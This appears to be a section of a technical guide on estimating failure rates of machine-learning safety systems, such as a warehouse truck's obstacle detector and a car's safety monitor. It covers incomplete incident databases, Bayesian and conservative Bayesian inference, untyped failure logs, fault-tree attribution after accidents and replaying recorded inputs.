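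Public databases have the same gaps. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, but according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the reports alone can't show how often an event happens. Many events go unreported, the device's role in an event may be unverified, and the database doesn't show how often each device is used. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023. Much of the information was missing, and many of the remaining entries were inaccurate or vague. The reports also contained nothing about the data used to train and validate the models.

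The US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. A company with ten crashes may therefore be safer than one with two. Several companies may also report the same crash, so the count can be too high as well as too low. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles travelled, so that crash rates could be calculated.

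NHTSA warns that the manufacturer of a privately owned car with driver assistance may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes that Ford learned about late. Ford found out about one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and about one in Philadelphia when federal investigators contacted the company a month afterwards.

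### When the system changes the outcome

By intervening, a safety system can also remove evidence about its own performance. If the truck stops for something in the aisle, nobody sees what would have happened if it had kept going. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss this problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, for a monitor in an automated car that either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes.

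When the monitor allows the manoeuvre and nothing else interferes, later recordings show whether that was right. When it intervenes, the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it from data recorded before the intervention. The analyst can run a simulated drive without the monitor and then replay it with the monitor switched on, or simulate the path the car would have taken, including the likely reactions of other road users. Salako and Muhammad warn that such a reconstruction depends on the simulation model and may not settle whether the intervention was right.

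If a truck's log doesn't record whether each stop was necessary, it doesn't show how many were false alarms. The miss rate is also affected, because its denominator includes the obstacles that the system correctly stopped for. Suppose the log shows 10 misses and 1,990 stops. If every stop was necessary, the miss rate is 0.5%. If 30% of the stops were for shadows, there were only 1,403 real obstacles, and the miss rate is 0.71%. The log can also leave out misses, since it may show an uneventful stop when the system fails to detect a pallet and a worker presses the emergency button before the truck reaches it.

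### Updating a test-based estimate

Bayesian updating combines test results with field counts. The formula (k + 1)/(n + 2) from Section 4 gives an estimate of 6/1,002, or 0.60%, for a test with 5 misses in 1,000. Adding the 19 misses in 2,000 field obstacles raises the estimate to 25/3,002, or 0.83%.

Adding the test and field counts assumes that the miss rate is the same in both, although published comparisons often show a higher rate in use. If the test had 50 misses in 10,000 cases, the combined estimate is 0.58%, while the field data alone give 1.0%. The larger the test, the more field data it takes to correct the combined estimate, even if the test was unrepresentative.

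The analyst can reduce this effect by giving each test case less weight. If ten test cases count as one, the larger test contributes 5 misses in 1,000, and the estimate rises to 0.83%. The weight depends on how closely the analyst judges the test to resemble the warehouse. When the field count is as unlikely under the test result as it is here, it is safer to rely on the field data and look for the cause of the difference.

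### The worst prior that fits the evidence

A full prior requires more detail than an assessor can usually justify. The assessor may be 90% sure, from the development process and earlier tests, that the network's miss rate is at most 0.1%, but have no basis for saying how likely each particular rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the least favourable result across all priors consistent with the beliefs the assessor can justify.

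Suppose this assessor wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.5%. The worst prior consists of two spikes. It puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that still meets the first belief, and 10% just above 0.5%, the rate that is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n obstacles without a miss,

confidence = 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.995ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at 187 obstacles. Without a prior belief, the binomial limit requires 598. The 90% belief therefore replaces more than two thirds of the testing, so it needs good evidence.

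After a single miss, the least favourable prior is one in which a good network hardly ever misses, so the miss is strong evidence that the network is bad. If the assessor can argue that no network of this kind has a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, it takes 950 obstacles with one miss to reach 95% confidence, about as many as without a prior. If the lowest believable rate is one in a million, it takes 1,850. If the assessor allows that the network might be perfect, no number of further successes is enough, since a perfect network could not have missed.

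The method is conservative only for the claim the assessor is testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will handle a given number of future demands without failure. The worst prior for that claim differs from the worst prior for an upper limit on the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one claim to assess another will be unjustifiably optimistic.

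The result also depends on the assumption that demands are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests that may be correlated, and even small departures from independence can matter a lot. In an example from Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, the assessor has some doubt about independence. Confidence in the software rises at first as failure-free demands accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may just mean that conditions have stayed easy.

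### Records that do not separate misses from false alarms

In the same paper, Salako and Muhammad show that a careful analysis of a coarse record can be too optimistic. In their model, each run of the car's monitor ends in a correct answer, a false alarm (with probability P) or a miss (with probability Q), so the total failure probability is P + Q. P and Q are shares of all runs, so Q is far smaller than the miss rate if few runs call for an intervention.

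Their example log has 50,000 runs, with two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct answers. A log that didn't separate false alarms from misses would show only four failures. They don't calculate a confidence from this log, but their formulas allow it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the total failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000, and can argue that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 1 in 40,000. The table gives the lowest confidence, over all priors that fit these beliefs, that the total failure probability is at most 2 in 10,000.

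| What the log shows | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|
| Four failures, type unknown | 98.5% |
| Two false alarms and two misses | 97.9% |
| Three failures of one type and one of the other | 90% |
| Four failures of the same type | 36% |

The last row is so low because the assessor believes a good monitor could raise three false alarms for every miss. Such a monitor would be unlikely to produce four misses and no false alarm, so that log would be evidence that the monitor is bad. If the log doesn't give the failure types, the formula counts all four failures alike and can't include this evidence.

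The beliefs about each type of error matter as much as the log. If the assessor can argue only that the total failure probability is at least 1 in 20,000, with no minimum for each type, the coarse log still gives 98.5%, but any log that identifies even one miss or false alarm gives zero. This is because the method assumes the worst case, in which a good monitor makes only the other type of error.

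The gap can be much larger for very low targets. In one of Salako and Muhammad's scenarios, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct answers. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has a minimum for each type, needs about 10 trillion more correct answers to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type would calculate that about a thousandth of that number is enough. With no failures, the two assessors get the same result.

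When a log doesn't record failure types, they calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures among the types and use the lowest. For four untyped failures, this gives 36% confidence instead of 98.5%. It is better to classify the failures from the recordings, which takes little work for four cases and also gives the analyst the count of misses that the fault tree needs. However, the analysis assumes correct labels, and many labels for interventions come from the simulations described above.

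### Which path led to the accident

After an accident, investigators can run the fault tree in the other direction. The top event has happened, and they want to know which cut set probably brought it about. Suppose an accident follows either from a sensor fault or from a network miss that the operator fails to catch:

```
Accident
└── OR
    ├── Sensor fault               0.0001
    └── AND
        ├── Network misses         0.004 or 0.34
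        └── Operator lapse         0.01
```

A cut set's share is its probability divided by the probability of the top event. The corresponding measure for a basic event is the Fussell-Vesely importance, which Haugen and Rausand define in *Importance of Basic Events* as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred.

| Value entered for the network | Sensor path | Network path | Network's share |
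|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.0001 | 0.00004 | 29% |
| 34% | 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 97% |

The two values are the test error and the miss rate of the same Dublin clot detector. An investigator who entered the test error in the fault tree instead of the miss rate would examine the sensor first and might leave the network in service.

These shares apply when the investigator knows only that an accident happened, and further evidence can change them quickly. If the log shows that the operator lapsed, then for a sensor fault to be the cause, it would have had to coincide with an unrelated lapse. The probability of that is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million, so the network's share is about 98% even with the wrong value of 0.4%. If a check shows that the sensor was working, the network's share is 100%.

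Once investigators know which basic events occurred, they no longer need the probabilities to find the cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies Halpern and Pearl's formal theory of causation to this situation. Under two of the theory's three definitions, every event in a minimal cut set that has fully occurred is a cause of the top event. If each event feeds only one gate, no other basic event is a cause. Suppose the sensor failed and the network missed, but the operator was alert. The sensor fault is the only cause, because the network's miss leads to the top event only if the operator also lapses.

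The way the analyst draws the tree can affect which events count as causes. The tree above is logically the same as an AND gate over two OR gates, one for "sensor fault or network miss" and one for "sensor fault or operator lapse". Both drawings have the same minimal cut sets and give the same probabilities, but under the oldest of the three definitions, the miss also counts as a cause in the second drawing because the gate above it was active. Investigators should therefore be cautious about assigning blame from the drawing alone.

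### Replaying the input

A trained network gives the same output for the same input, so investigators can rerun the same version of the network on the recorded image with the same settings. If the network misses the obstacle again, it failed in the accident. If it detects the obstacle, the fault may be elsewhere, for example in an image that arrived late or an alert that never reached the brakes. Investigators need a log of the software version and the exact input to run this test.

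Replaying the accident image does not show how often the network fails in the field. Running the image 10,000 times gives 10,000 misses, but the field miss rate depends on how often the network receives images that it gets wrong. To estimate that rate, investigators need other inputs comparable to the one in the accident, and they have to decide which inputs count as comparable.

Suppose the truck hit a pallet at night while its lens was dusty. The field log contains 1,000 labelled obstacles, and the table shows the miss rate for increasingly narrow groups of these obstacles. The last column gives the network's share of the accident probability if the accident tree above applies to the truck.

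| Comparable inputs | Misses | Miss rate | 95% interval | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All obstacles | 17 of 1,000 | 1.7% | 1.0–2.7% | 63% |
| At night | 8 of 100 | 8% | 4–15% | 89% |
| At night with a dusty lens | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% | 97% |
| The same image | every replay | 100% | | 99% |

Each row covers a different group of cases, and the estimates for narrower groups are based on fewer cases. The last column also depends on the assumption that the sensor and the operator do as well at night as on average. An operator may lapse more often in the dark, and dust may damage the sensor too, so investigators who narrow the cases used to estimate the network's failure probability should do the same for the other basic events.

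Salako and Muhammad call such a group an operational slice. One example is a car in a city on a dry day, at a junction with traffic lights, travelling at 10 to 15 metres per second with a particular software version. In their invented log of six consecutive runs of the monitor, three runs call for an intervention. The monitor intervenes in two of these and misses the third. One of the correct interventions happens at 15.1 metres per second, just outside the slice, so the miss rate is one in two within the slice and one in three if neighbouring speeds are included. Three cases are too few to make either rate usable, but the choice of which speeds to include also affects the miss rate in larger logs.

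Investigators should define the group of cases from recorded conditions, such as light and lens cleanliness, before they look at the misses, and report the rates for neighbouring groups. Because they already know that the network failed, they may otherwise narrow the group until its miss rate looks high, or widen it until the accident looks like bad luck. They should also leave out the accident itself if it was the reason for collecting the data. If they label 99 other obstacles from the same night and find no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 3%. Counting the accident as an ordinary case would make the observed miss rate 1 in 100.

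Which miss rate to use depends on the decision. To decide whether the truck can work tonight, the warehouse needs the miss rate at night with the lens in its current state. To revise the basic event in the fault tree, the analyst needs the miss rates for all conditions, weighted by how often the truck will encounter each one.
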